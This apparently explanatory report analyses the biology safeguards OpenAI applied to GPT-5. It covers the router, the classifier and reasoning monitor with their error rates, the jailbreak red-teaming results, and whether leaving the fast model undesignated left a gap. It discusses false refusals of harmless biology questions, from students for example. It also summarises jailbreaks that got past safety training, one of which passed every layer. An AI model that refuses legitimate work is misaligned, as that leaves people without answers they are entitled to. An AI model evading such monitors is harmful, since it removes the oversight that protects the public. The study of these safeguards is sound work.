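High effort can help more on hard problems than average scores suggest. Across the ten sets of science questions that Li and colleagues combined, it raised GPT-5's score by only 3 points. On 1,260 of those questions, which they selected because o3-mini or o4-mini had answered them wrongly at low effort and correctly at high effort, GPT-5 gained 12 points. Choosing questions this way would be expected to produce a bigger gain. Still, people who checked a sample of the low-effort failures attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning and the rest to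 missing knowledge. A long laboratory project would presumably involve some problems of this kind.

Li and colleagues also tried to separate what a model knows from what it can do with that knowledge. They extracted facts from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and gave them to weaker open models along with the questions. Given these facts, ordinary models scored at least 10% higher than versions of the same models that had extra reasoning training but did not get the facts. When both kinds received the same facts, the reasoning versions did better. Reasoning therefore helped somewhat by itself, but finding the right knowledge was a major bottleneck.

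In a further experiment, the researchers took facts from a reasoning model and gave them to the ordinary model it had been built from. The ordinary model improved even when it already had those facts stored. It had failed to recall them when needed, and reasoning training seems to help with this kind of recall.

If the same holds for GPT-5, which is much stronger than the models in these experiments, the fast model may have contained more useful biology than its answers to a one-off test suggest. In a real conversation, a user can ask follow-up questions or supply material from elsewhere, doing some of the work that a thinking model does on its own. A person with laboratory experience would be fairly good at this. Novices, the group the High threshold concerns, would be worse because they often wouldn't know what to ask, so the thinking model's advantage could be larger for them than the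 scores suggest.

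## Which safeguards a question met in August 2025

For most people who asked ChatGPT a biology question in August 2025, a router chose which GPT-5 model answered. The choice mattered because OpenAI documented its special biology safeguards for only two of the models the router could choose, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### How ChatGPT picked a model

According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer would need tools, and what the user explicitly wanted. Typing "think hard about this" counted as an explicit request for the thinking model. OpenAI also kept retraining the router on data from real use, such as when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and how often answers were correct.

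All of these concern the quality of the answer rather than whether the question is dangerous. A hard laboratory question would often have reached the thinking model and its biology safeguards, but only because it was hard. An easier question on the same subject could have stayed with the fast model. Outsiders can't say how often that happened. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI didn't disclose.

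The router's behavior also changed from one day to the next. On August 8, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" on August 7, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the post. Altman didn't explain where messages went during the outage, but his description suggests that the fast model answered many that the thinking model should have. He also announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", the point at which it switches between models. The same question could therefore have met different safeguards on August 7 and August 9.

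Users also had some control. At launch, according to Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits*, the rules depended on the plan:

| Plan | Ordinary GPT-5 messages | Messages with GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 every 5 hours, then GPT-5 mini | 1 a day |
| Plus | 80 every 3 hours, then GPT-5 mini | 200 a week, if selected by hand |
| Pro | Unlimited | Unlimited |

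Messages that the router sent to the thinking model didn't count toward these limits. Plus subscribers disliked the weekly cap, and within days Altman raised it to 3,000 messages and doubled the ordinary allowance to 160, as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported. Android Authority later described a menu that let Plus subscribers choose automatic routing, the fast model, the thinking model or its mini version. Free users had only automatic routing.

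The Decoder (2025) reported, in an update after launch, that starting the following week, mini versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking would take over when users reached their caps. This makes it more likely that a user who ran out of fast-model messages continued on gpt-5-main-mini, which the documented biology safeguards did not cover.

Developers using the API bypassed the router because they specified a model in each request. A question sent to gpt-5 went to the thinking model, and one sent to gpt-5-chat-latest went to the fast model.

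### How many people reached a thinking model

On August 10, Altman posted what seem to be the only usage figures OpenAI made public that month. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to the posts quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Increasing Rate Limits for Reasoning*. Willison pointed out that the earlier figures show how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o to a reasoning model.

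GPT-5 led many more people to use a thinking model, and therefore to be covered by the strongest safeguards. But on a typical day, about 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers still didn't use a thinking model.

These figures count users, so they are a poor guide to the share of messages. Someone who received one answer from gpt-5-thinking and forty from gpt-5-main counts the same as someone who used gpt-5-thinking all day. Altman also reported the figures only three days after launch, when the rollout had barely finished, and said he expected the use of reasoning to increase greatly. We can conclude only that the fast models handled most of ChatGPT's conversations in the first days, which matches OpenAI's description of the design.

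### The biology safeguards, layer by layer

The safeguards rest on a classification of biological content into three kinds, which OpenAI sets out in the system card:

- *Biological weaponization* is help that has almost no legitimate use, such as help with getting around the screening of DNA orders.
- *High-risk dual-use biology* is help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. It includes a good deal of vaccine and drug research.
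- *Low-risk dual-use biology* covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI used this classification first in training. It taught gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini the same rules as ChatGPT agent: no help with weaponization, and no detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A vaccine researcher could therefore get a general answer but not a working protocol. (The version planned for vetted researchers would answer dual-use questions in detail and still block weaponization.)

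Since training sometimes fails, two automated checks ran during the conversation. A fast "topical classifier" checked whether the content was about biology. Biology content then went to a "reasoning monitor", a second model that determined which category, if any, an answer belonged to and whether the user could see it. In each turn, OpenAI ran these checks on the user's message, calls to outside tools, and the final answer.

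| Check | What it has to tell apart | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology from everything else | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | Weaponization and risky dual-use content from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Recall is the share of relevant content that a check catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant. The topical classifier therefore missed about 4% of biology conversations, which presumably never reached the reasoning monitor. Its false alarms did little harm because they only led to a second check. The monitor's errors matter more. On the hard cases, it missed about 16% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. In real use, such a false alarm would leave a legitimate question unanswered.

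OpenAI made the monitor's test deliberately difficult by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, so the monitor probably catches more than 84% of dangerous content in ordinary use. Its precision is harder to guess because real conversations contain easier cases but also far fewer dangerous ones. False alarms could therefore outnumber correct ones even if the false alarm rate is low.

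The accuracy figures come from testing for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reused the agent's classifier and monitor for GPT-5 without testing them further. This seems reasonable because the classifier and monitor read text, whichever model wrote it. It also suggests that OpenAI could have applied the same checks to gpt-5-main without developing new ones, though this would have required far more computation.

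In addition to the real-time checks, OpenAI used account enforcement, much as it had for ChatGPT agent. It scanned conversations with the two covered models for violations, and its human reviewers included experts in biological threats. It also looked for banned users returning under other accounts.

A ban can't take back an answer that the user has already read. OpenAI argues that severe harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning, which gives it time to notice. The Wall Street Journal's 2026 investigation is a partial test of this argument. OpenAI found and banned the users, but some had already received answers that biology and terrorism experts later judged "deadly accurate", according to Pearl's summary. OpenAI didn't notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it notifies them when it considers a danger credible, and The Decoder adds that the law didn't require a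 report.

### Extra controls for developers

gpt-5-thinking was the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, where the company often can't see who is asking. A developer's app may have thousands of users, and either the developer or one of those users might be looking for dangerous information.

OpenAI offered developers a safety identifier, a code they attach to each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating the code by scrambling a username or email address, so that OpenAI never receives the original. Developers didn't have to use identifiers, but OpenAI would recommend them to a developer if it saw repeated requests for harmful biology, and could withdraw access if the developer declined.

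Once OpenAI could tell users apart, it could act against a single user by holding back an answer until the monitor had cleared it, stopping an answer partway through, or rejecting all of that user's future requests. According to OpenAI's developer guide, an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI could also ask developers for payment or identity details. It screened requests for biological danger even from customers whose contracts prevent it from storing their data.

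### How well the layers held

OpenAI measured its safety training on two sets of biology prompts:

| Test set | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs | 82.9% safe | 92.1% safe | 93.6% safe |
| Risky and borderline prompts resembling real use | 89.9% safe | 95.7% safe | 96.8% safe |

Both GPT-5 thinking models did clearly better than o3, and the mini version did slightly better than the full one. On the harder set, gpt-5-thinking also beat ChatGPT agent's 87.9%. OpenAI published no score for gpt-5-main on either set, so its resistance to dangerous biology questions in particular is unknown.

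The outside tests suggest that the monitor provided much of the protection. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biology to look for jailbreaks through the API, and in about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for developing a weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

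On a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, testers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples. The monitor would have blocked 58 of them, and the other two were grading errors.

The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that bypassed the model's training without making its answers worse, but the monitor flagged the output. Another attack got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the system card. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, spent 80 hours testing the safeguards and found no complete attack that also produced good answers. It found one attack that might have evaded the monitoring, but that attack made the answers substantially worse.

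These are OpenAI's own summaries, and "would have blocked" is weaker evidence than a demonstration on the finished product. But they agree that skilled people could sometimes get gpt-5-thinking to produce forbidden material, and that the monitor then caught nearly all of it. The monitor's scope is therefore important. OpenAI says its automated checks covered all real-world use of gpt-5-thinking (including the pro setting) and gpt-5-thinking-mini. It doesn't say what biology monitoring, if any, covered gpt-5-main.

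### What covered the fast model

OpenAI trained every GPT-5 model, including the fast one, with a safety method called safe completions. OpenAI illustrates the method with a question about fireworks, which could come from someone repairing a display or someone planning harm. The model can answer in general terms without determining the user's intent.

There is some evidence that safe completions helped gpt-5-main. In a test built to resemble long, difficult conversations with real users, it did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for violent and nonviolent illicit advice, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual exploitation failures mild. It had also become worse at prioritizing instructions from OpenAI and developers over those from users, which OpenAI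 promised to fix.

OpenAI's usage policies applied to all its products, including the fast model, so anyone who sought a weapon through gpt-5-main broke the rules and could lose their account. OpenAI may also have been monitoring these conversations, since there is no sign that it switched off the biology monitors it had announced in June 2025. These monitors may have been the same two checks or something much lighter, and may have blocked answers or only flagged accounts.

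The clearest difference between the two models is in their resistance to jailbreaks. On the test of known jailbreaks that had already separated o3 from GPT-4o, these are the shares of safe responses:

| Subject of the prompts | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 93.4% | 93.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Violence | 94.8% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 97.8% | 98.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
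| Sexual content | 96.7% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |

In a test using jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers about nonviolent crime 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. gpt-5-main was no more resistant than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, while gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 in every category. Because the jailbreaks were already known and none of the four categories was biology, the gap may not be the same for questions about pathogens. But gpt-5-thinking did better than gpt-5-main in all four categories, so gpt-5-main is unlikely to be the safer model on biology.

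OpenAI documented monitoring for the thinking model, which also had the stronger safety training, but described none for the fast model, which jailbreaks defeated more often. The fast model's failures would have been less useful to an attacker if it was much weaker at practical biology, but the published scores don't show whether it was.

### A student's failed cell culture

Suppose a biology student on the free plan thaws a common line of animal cells for a class, and two days later most of them are dead. The student asks ChatGPT for help over an afternoon. The models in this table are plausible guesses, since nobody outside OpenAI can predict exactly which model the router will pick.

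| The student's message | Likely model | Checks documented for that model | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks why the growth medium has turned from pink to yellow | gpt-5-main | Safe completions; usage policies | Whether any biology monitor reads the exchange |
| Describes the whole procedure and asks what went wrong | gpt-5-thinking | Biology safety training; topical classifier; reasoning monitor; account enforcement | Whether the monitor also reads the earlier exchange with gpt-5-main |
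| Asks for the answer as a short checklist | gpt-5-main | Safe completions; usage policies | Whether any monitor reads the checklist |
| Sends one more question after reaching the 10-message limit | A mini model | The full set if it is gpt-5-thinking-mini; safe completions and usage policies if it is gpt-5-main-mini | Which mini model answers |

The second message goes through the most checks. The topical classifier would very probably flag it as biology and pass it to the reasoning monitor, which would then have to classify the answer under OpenAI's categories. Advice on rescuing a cell culture goes beyond the low-risk category because it helps someone do laboratory work, but ordinary animal cells in a dish are hardly the kind of self-replicating agent that the high-risk category covers. The sensible verdict is that the answer belongs to no dangerous category and the student can see it.

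If the monitor got this wrong, the student might wait longer or receive no answer. A later OpenAI help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

For the third message, gpt-5-main would normally receive the earlier conversation, including the advice from gpt-5-thinking, so it can turn that advice into a checklist without working out the problem again. OpenAI says it scans "conversations with" the two covered thinking models for account enforcement. That could mean the whole conversation, including the checklist, or only the turns those models answered.

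The student might not have noticed any of these changes. Altman promised on August 8 to make it clearer which model was answering, but on August 10 he said the new display was still coming soon.

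## Whether designating single variants is coherent in a routed product

In the example of the failed cell culture, a single conversation passes back and forth between a model with documented biology safeguards and a model without them. The rule behind this odd arrangement could still be sound. Judging it involves three questions: whether it is logically consistent, whether it did enough to limit the risk, and whether anyone outside OpenAI could check. These need separate answers because a consistent rule can rest on a bad measurement, and a rule that works can be impossible to verify.

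### What the framework judges

Whether the rule is consistent depends partly on what OpenAI has to judge. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses three terms for the thing that can reach the High threshold, and defines none of them. The threshold describes what a "model" can do for a novice. OpenAI runs tests to find out whether a "covered system" has reached it, and the scores it sets in advance indicate that a "deployment" may have reached it. The choice of term affects what OpenAI has to do about gpt-5-main:

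| If OpenAI judges | That means | Consequence for gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | Every GPT-5 variant separately | OpenAI tests it, and it needs no special safeguards if it falls short of High |
| The system | ChatGPT, with the router and every model behind it | It is part of a High system, so OpenAI has to account for any severe harm that could come through it |
| The deployment | Everything OpenAI released on August 7, including through the API | The same, and OpenAI also has to account for gpt-5-chat-latest |

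OpenAI opens the GPT-5 system card by calling GPT-5 "a unified system", which suggests that the designation should apply to the whole system. Even a system-wide designation wouldn't automatically require a monitor on gpt-5-main. OpenAI chooses safeguards to block particular routes to severe harm, and gpt-5-main needs none of its own if it is too weak to provide such a route. The choice between designating the system and designating single variants therefore matters less than it seems to, because OpenAI has to know roughly how capable gpt-5-main is either way.

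One possible way around this is that OpenAI decided gpt-5-main wasn't a frontier model, because it was weaker than gpt-5-thinking, and so didn't need the tests. The framework covers deployments with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. Its main example is every "frontier model" OpenAI plans to release, and the two it names, o1 and o3, are both thinking models. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles ambiguous cases. Excluding gpt-5-main would have been lenient, since it was the new default model of such a popular product.

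OpenAI tests at a model's most capable settings, which for ChatGPT as a whole means gpt-5-thinking-pro. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, recommends running every Preparedness test on the pro version alone unless OpenAI is short of time. Testing only that version is a good way to measure the most ChatGPT can do, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI can safely exempt a weaker variant. The split designation calls for more testing than a blanket one because OpenAI needs an upper estimate of gpt-5-main's own capability to exempt it, whereas results from the strongest variant are enough to designate them all.

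A footnote in the framework covers models that OpenAI derives from other models, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If OpenAI has found the original model to be below High, the new one ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe it is significantly more capable. OpenAI offers no such exemption for models it distills from a High model.

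OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it made gpt-5-main. If it distilled gpt-5-main from gpt-5-thinking, the footnote doesn't exempt gpt-5-main from testing. If it built gpt-5-main from something like GPT-4o, the exemption might apply, although the new model's large improvement on health questions would be a reason to reconsider. The footnote also doesn't cover gpt-5-thinking's case, since OpenAI never found that model to be above or below the threshold. A model that OpenAI treats as High should count as High for this purpose too, because otherwise the precaution would lapse as soon as OpenAI made a smaller copy.

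The framework has no category for precautionary designations. But OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding, so acting early fits the policy. OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still addressing the risk. That favors covering two variants rather than all, if two are enough.

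The framework's text therefore permits the split if OpenAI had good grounds for thinking that gpt-5-main fell short of High capability. The rewrite of the framework that Constantin reported in August 2026 would be a good opportunity to define the three terms, although a model's hacking ability prompted that rewrite.

### When a split leaves no gap

Suppose we could express each variant's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon as a single number. The router decides what share of messages each variant answers, so it affects the share-weighted average of these numbers. It doesn't affect the highest number among the variants a user can reach. A determined attacker cares about the highest, and would be unlikely to let the router choose the model.

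A partial designation leaves no gap as long as *U*, the highest *c* that a user can reach without the biology safeguards, is below *T*. Every variant at or above *T* must therefore have the safeguards on every route to it, including the router, the model menu, the fallback after a usage limit, and the API.

Here is an example with three invented variants and a threshold of 50:

| Variant | Invented score | Share of messages before the router is retrained | Share afterward |
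|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 41 | 80% | 30% |
| Small thinking | 52 | 15% | 30% |
| Full thinking | 57 | 5% | 40% |
| *Average answer* | | *43.5* | *50.7* |

If OpenAI judged the product by its average answer, retraining the router would push it over the threshold, even though a determined user could get an answer scoring 57 both before and after. Worse, OpenAI could bring the product back under the threshold by sending more people to the fast model, without making anything safer. Judging variants separately avoids this problem, which matters in a product whose router keeps changing.

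Whether there is a gap depends on which variants have safeguards, and where:

- If both thinking variants have them everywhere, *U* is 41 and there is no gap.
- If only the full thinking variant has them, *U* is 52. Anyone who uses up their allowance and falls back to the small one gets through the gap.
- If both have them in ChatGPT but not in the API, *U* is 57, and the designation achieves very little.

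OpenAI documented the first of these arrangements, so the rule is logically consistent if gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano were all below the threshold.

The single number is a simplification, because making a weapon takes several skills and one variant can be better than another at some and worse at others. For example, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking-mini ranked in opposite orders on OpenAI's health and general knowledge tests. The risk depends on whether a variant has enough of the right skills together to get a novice through the whole process of making a weapon.

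Why not avoid the whole problem by putting the safeguards on everything? The main reason is that they also block legitimate biology. Suppose the fast model gets a million biology questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that the monitor catches 84 of the dangerous ones, about its rate on OpenAI's hard cases, and wrongly blocks one harmless question in 200. Each day, OpenAI would stop 84 dangerous answers and withhold about 5,000 harmless ones, mostly from students and researchers. (Apart from the 84, these numbers are invented too.)

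Whether the fast model should have the same safeguards depends on how capable it is. Refusing some harmless questions would be justified if the model could really help a novice make a weapon that might kill thousands, but not if it could offer little more than a library can. OpenAI accepted such refusals for gpt-5-thinking, and says in the system card its policy is conservative enough that refusing a harmless question is the more likely mistake.

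OpenAI also had options between full safeguards and none. Under the framework, it can deal with a route to harm by making the model refuse reliably, by catching malicious users before they do too much damage, or by limiting access to people it trusts. It could have had a monitor read gpt-5-main's biology conversations and flag suspicious accounts without blocking any answers. That would have used computing power and reduced users' privacy, but the student would still have received an answer. The monitors OpenAI announced in June 2025 may already have done this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another compromise, in which all three variants count as High but the safeguards differ according to what each can do.

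### Whether the split limited the risk

Hardly anyone seems to have debated the split in public. Mowshowitz discussed the biology safeguards at length in his review, but he took the High designation as given and doesn't seem to have asked why it didn't cover gpt-5-main. Some criticism of OpenAI's testing also applies to the split, and other objections follow from the condition that *U* stay below *T*.

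gpt-5-main may have been more capable than OpenAI thought. In the example, the fast variant scores 41 against a threshold of 50. A prompting method that added ten points would put this undesignated variant above the threshold without any change to the product. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound and says it takes the uncertainty into account, but gives no figure for it. A safer condition would be that the fast variant's score plus an allowance for error stays below the threshold *T*.

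Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the related complaint that OpenAI hadn't trained a "bio max" version of GPT-5 to find out how dangerous it could become in biology. OpenAI had done this for its weaker open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them. Adler thought the omission might be one reason OpenAI had no definitive evidence about GPT-5's risk. If he is right about gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI must also lack definitive evidence about gpt-5-main, for which it described no biology testing.

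OpenAI can fairly reply that anyone can download gpt-oss and retrain it, while people who use GPT-5 through ChatGPT can't. Under its framework, OpenAI matches its testing to the access that attackers will have, and it gives retraining as an example of what to try when it plans to release a model's weights. Mowshowitz understood why OpenAI didn't run the retraining test on GPT-5, but he would have liked to see it anyway and asked OpenAI to run it before letting customers fine-tune the model. The difference in access justifies skipping this one demanding test, but not the ordinary tests for gpt-5-main, if OpenAI did skip them.

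A second objection is that two variants could each be below the threshold but jointly above it, if each supplies something the other lacks. Users of a routed product combine models without trying to. Mowshowitz's second post under the same title quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to GPT-5, warning that the model "might even switch within a single conversation".

For GPT-5, the safeguards on the thinking models limit this problem. A monitor checks what gpt-5-thinking adds to a conversation, so gpt-5-main should mostly receive material that has already passed that check. The remaining danger is that harmless pieces add up to something harmful. The card discusses a version of this, in which a user asks for slightly more detail each time or combines information from separate sessions. OpenAI thinks the risk is low because novices in one of its studies gained no significant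 advantage.

That seems to be the July study of ChatGPT agent, in which participants used a single protected model. It is weak evidence about conversations that move between a protected model and an unprotected one. OpenAI also says it tested the finished system end to end inside ChatGPT, which could have revealed such problems. But the three bioweapons exercises it describes in detail targeted gpt-5-thinking, with o3 for comparison, and none tested the router.

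The precautionary nature of the designation creates a different difficulty. Keep the three invented scores but raise the threshold to 60. The full thinking variant, at 57, is now in roughly the position that OpenAI described for gpt-5-thinking, close to the threshold but not clearly over it. A strict rule would designate nothing. A precautionary rule designates every variant within some margin of the threshold, and the result depends on the size of the margin:

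| Margin below 60 | Variants designated |
|---|---|
| 0 points | None |
| 5 points | Full thinking |
| 10 points | Full thinking and small thinking |
| 20 points | All three |

OpenAI's actual coverage looks like the 10-point row, but OpenAI published no margin, so outsiders can't tell how far gpt-5-main fell below the cutoff.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued earlier in 2025 that thresholds as high as OpenAI's make sense only if the company acts when it thinks a model might reach them. He was writing about AI self-improvement, but the argument works equally well for biology. It supports having a margin but doesn't indicate how wide the margin should be. Wherever the margin ends, a model just outside it will look much like one just inside it. So even if gpt-5-main was "only slightly weaker," that alone wouldn't make the line arbitrary, though not having decided where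 the line was would.

OpenAI's other reason for the designation was readiness, which doesn't depend on a margin. But rehearsing safeguards on the thinking models does nothing to protect people from gpt-5-main.

The product also changed after OpenAI had assessed it. Retraining the router is a limited problem because it moves messages between variants without changing what any of them can do. It can change how many dangerous questions reach an unprotected model, but it can't raise *U* unless it opens an unprotected route to a stronger model. Some changes probably helped. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test that would temporarily route sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model, one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The test wasn't aimed at biology, but it shows how much routing could change within two months.

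Updates to the fast model are more serious because they can raise *U* directly. The framework covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can't know whether an increase is unexpectedly large without measuring it, so it has to run at least a quick test on every update. An exemption for a fast model is therefore only as reliable as the latest test. GPT-5's exemption didn't carry over to *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a fast model that OpenAI released within a year of GPT-5's launch and treated as High.

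Even if gpt-5-main was closer to the threshold than OpenAI believed, leaving it uncovered may not have added much danger, because would-be attackers could have used other models. On the text-only questions in SecureBio's virology test, xAI's Grok 4 scored 45.8% and gpt-5-thinking scored 46.0%, and gpt-5-main was probably weaker than both. OpenAI didn't use this argument. If it had, its framework would have required it to do so publicly.

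The split was probably adequate in August 2025. The best evidence is indirect. Even gpt-5-thinking hadn't clearly reached the threshold, and OpenAI's earlier fast models had been much worse than its thinking models at practical virology. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion because it includes no biology score for the model whose exemption mattered most.

### Whether outsiders could check

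Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. It rated o1 Medium for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium in version 2 because those levels had played no part in how it ran its preparedness work. Mowshowitz regretted the change because he thought the levels helped people compare models and ask how dangerous a Medium one was.

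The change matters more when OpenAI treats models in the same release differently. OpenAI would presumably have published a rating for gpt-5-main under the old system, but now the model has no label, and the lack of one doesn't show whether it is far below High or just below it.

OpenAI's promise to publish test results and reasoning for major deployments doesn't settle whether a High designation should apply to a single model or a whole deployment. If it applies to the whole deployment, OpenAI kept the promise by publishing tests of the strongest model. But then it treated the whole deployment as High, and it should have explained why gpt-5-main needed no biology safeguards. If it applies to each model separately, OpenAI didn't owe that explanation, but it should have published gpt-5-main's own biology results. OpenAI discusses neither in the card. The ambiguity therefore works in OpenAI's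 favor, intentionally or not, both when it reports results and when it applies safeguards.

Users had trouble telling which model they were talking to. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the router picked the wrong model. The router also seemed inconsistent, since Mollick reported that GPT-5 classed one of his problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. If it was equally inconsistent with biology, two people who asked the same question could have had different protections, and an outside tester who asked it once would have learned little.

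OpenAI quickly fixed part of this. On August 9, 2025, it announced that users could see which model had answered by hovering over the menu for regenerating a response. This was less conspicuous than the display Altman had promised. In September, Turley said ChatGPT would also name the active model if asked. Neither feature shows whether a monitor checked the exchange.

OpenAI has good reasons to withhold some information from users. Telling them that a conversation is unmonitored would help people who want to misuse the model, and OpenAI published only a summary of its Safeguards Report partly because the full version could help attackers. This is a reason to let trusted reviewers check on the public's behalf, which OpenAI did to some extent by giving the UK AI Security Institute the design of its monitors, its policy on biological content, and the monitors' chains of thought. But it reports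 the institute's findings only for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's own employees may have been better able to check, since the framework lets them request a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendation.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) doubt that clearer rules would have helped. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, they analyzed the framework with a method from the study of designed objects, which distinguishes between what an object allows, encourages, requests and demands. They concluded that the framework requests some evaluations but demands none, because the CEO can bypass them.

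They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, a strict standard that few company policies would meet. But their point about the CEO applies here. Even if the framework had plainly required OpenAI to test gpt-5-main for biological risk, outsiders couldn't have forced the company to do it, and they could have learned whether it had only if OpenAI chose to publish the result.

OpenAI could easily have published gpt-5-main's TroubleshootingBench score as well. It would have shown roughly how far apart the fast and thinking models were, without giving attackers anything useful.

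## How the fast models came to be designated High, November 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology but gave no designation to gpt-5-main, ChatGPT's default. It first designated a fast model High nine months later, and has since done the same for the smallest and fastest models in its newer families.

| Release | Fast or smaller models | Their biology designation |
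|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | gpt-5-main | None |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | GPT-5.1 Instant | Unclear, because OpenAI called "GPT-5.1" High without separating the models |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 (by March 2026) | GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | None, by OpenAI's later account |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | High |
| GPT-5.6 (July and August 2026) | Terra, Luna | High |
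| GPT-6 (September 2026) | Sol, Luna | High |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Sol | High |

### A fast model that can stop to think

The difference between fast and thinking models began to narrow in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the fast model, now called Instant, had gained "adaptive reasoning", which lets it decide when to think before responding. The router stayed, under the name GPT-5.1 Auto, and still picked a model for a typical message. If it picked Instant, Instant then determined whether to reason.

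This weakened part of the rationale for the August split. At GPT-5's launch, ChatGPT users could get long reasoning only from the thinking models, which had biology safeguards, including monitoring. With GPT-5.1, a user could ask Instant a hard laboratory question and still get some reasoning. If Instant lacked the safeguards, the most capable model available without them had probably become more capable. People outside OpenAI couldn't tell by how much, because the addendum has no biology scores for either GPT-5.1 model.

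It is unclear whether GPT-5.1 Instant had the safeguards for High capability. In the addendum covering GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, OpenAI wrote that it was still treating "GPT-5.1 as High risk" for biology and chemistry and keeping the matching safeguards in place. It didn't specify which model it meant, so the natural reading is that both were High. But in May 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant the first Instant model it was treating as High, which can't be right if GPT-5.1 Instant already was.

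The May statement is probably the accurate one, and "GPT-5.1" in the November sentence was most likely shorthand for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI began that sentence with "As we did for GPT-5 at launch", and at launch it had designated only gpt-5-thinking. In the same paragraph, it switched to the plural "GPT-5.1 models" when it said they had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It also repeated the "first Instant model" claim several times in May, so the claim is unlikely to have been a mistake. Still, someone who read the addendum in November 2025 would reasonably have concluded that the designation covered the fast model.

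One improvement didn't depend on the designation. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than its predecessor on the test of known jailbreaks, where gpt-5-main had shown no progress over GPT-4o.

### Separate releases for the two lines

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was releasing its fast and thinking models separately. On March 3 it introduced a new fast model, GPT‑5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the approach to safety as "largely the same" as for GPT-5.2 Instant. Together with the May statement, this means that OpenAI treated neither Instant model as High.

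GPT-5.4 Thinking followed two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents it as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not make a GPT-5.3 Thinking or a GPT-5.4 Instant.

In August 2025, it was unclear which models a designation covered. Separate releases removed that ambiguity because a system card for a single fast model has to address that model.

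### GPT-5.5 Instant and the cybersecurity decision

OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5, 2026, and designated the model High in both biology and cybersecurity. It explained only the cybersecurity decision.

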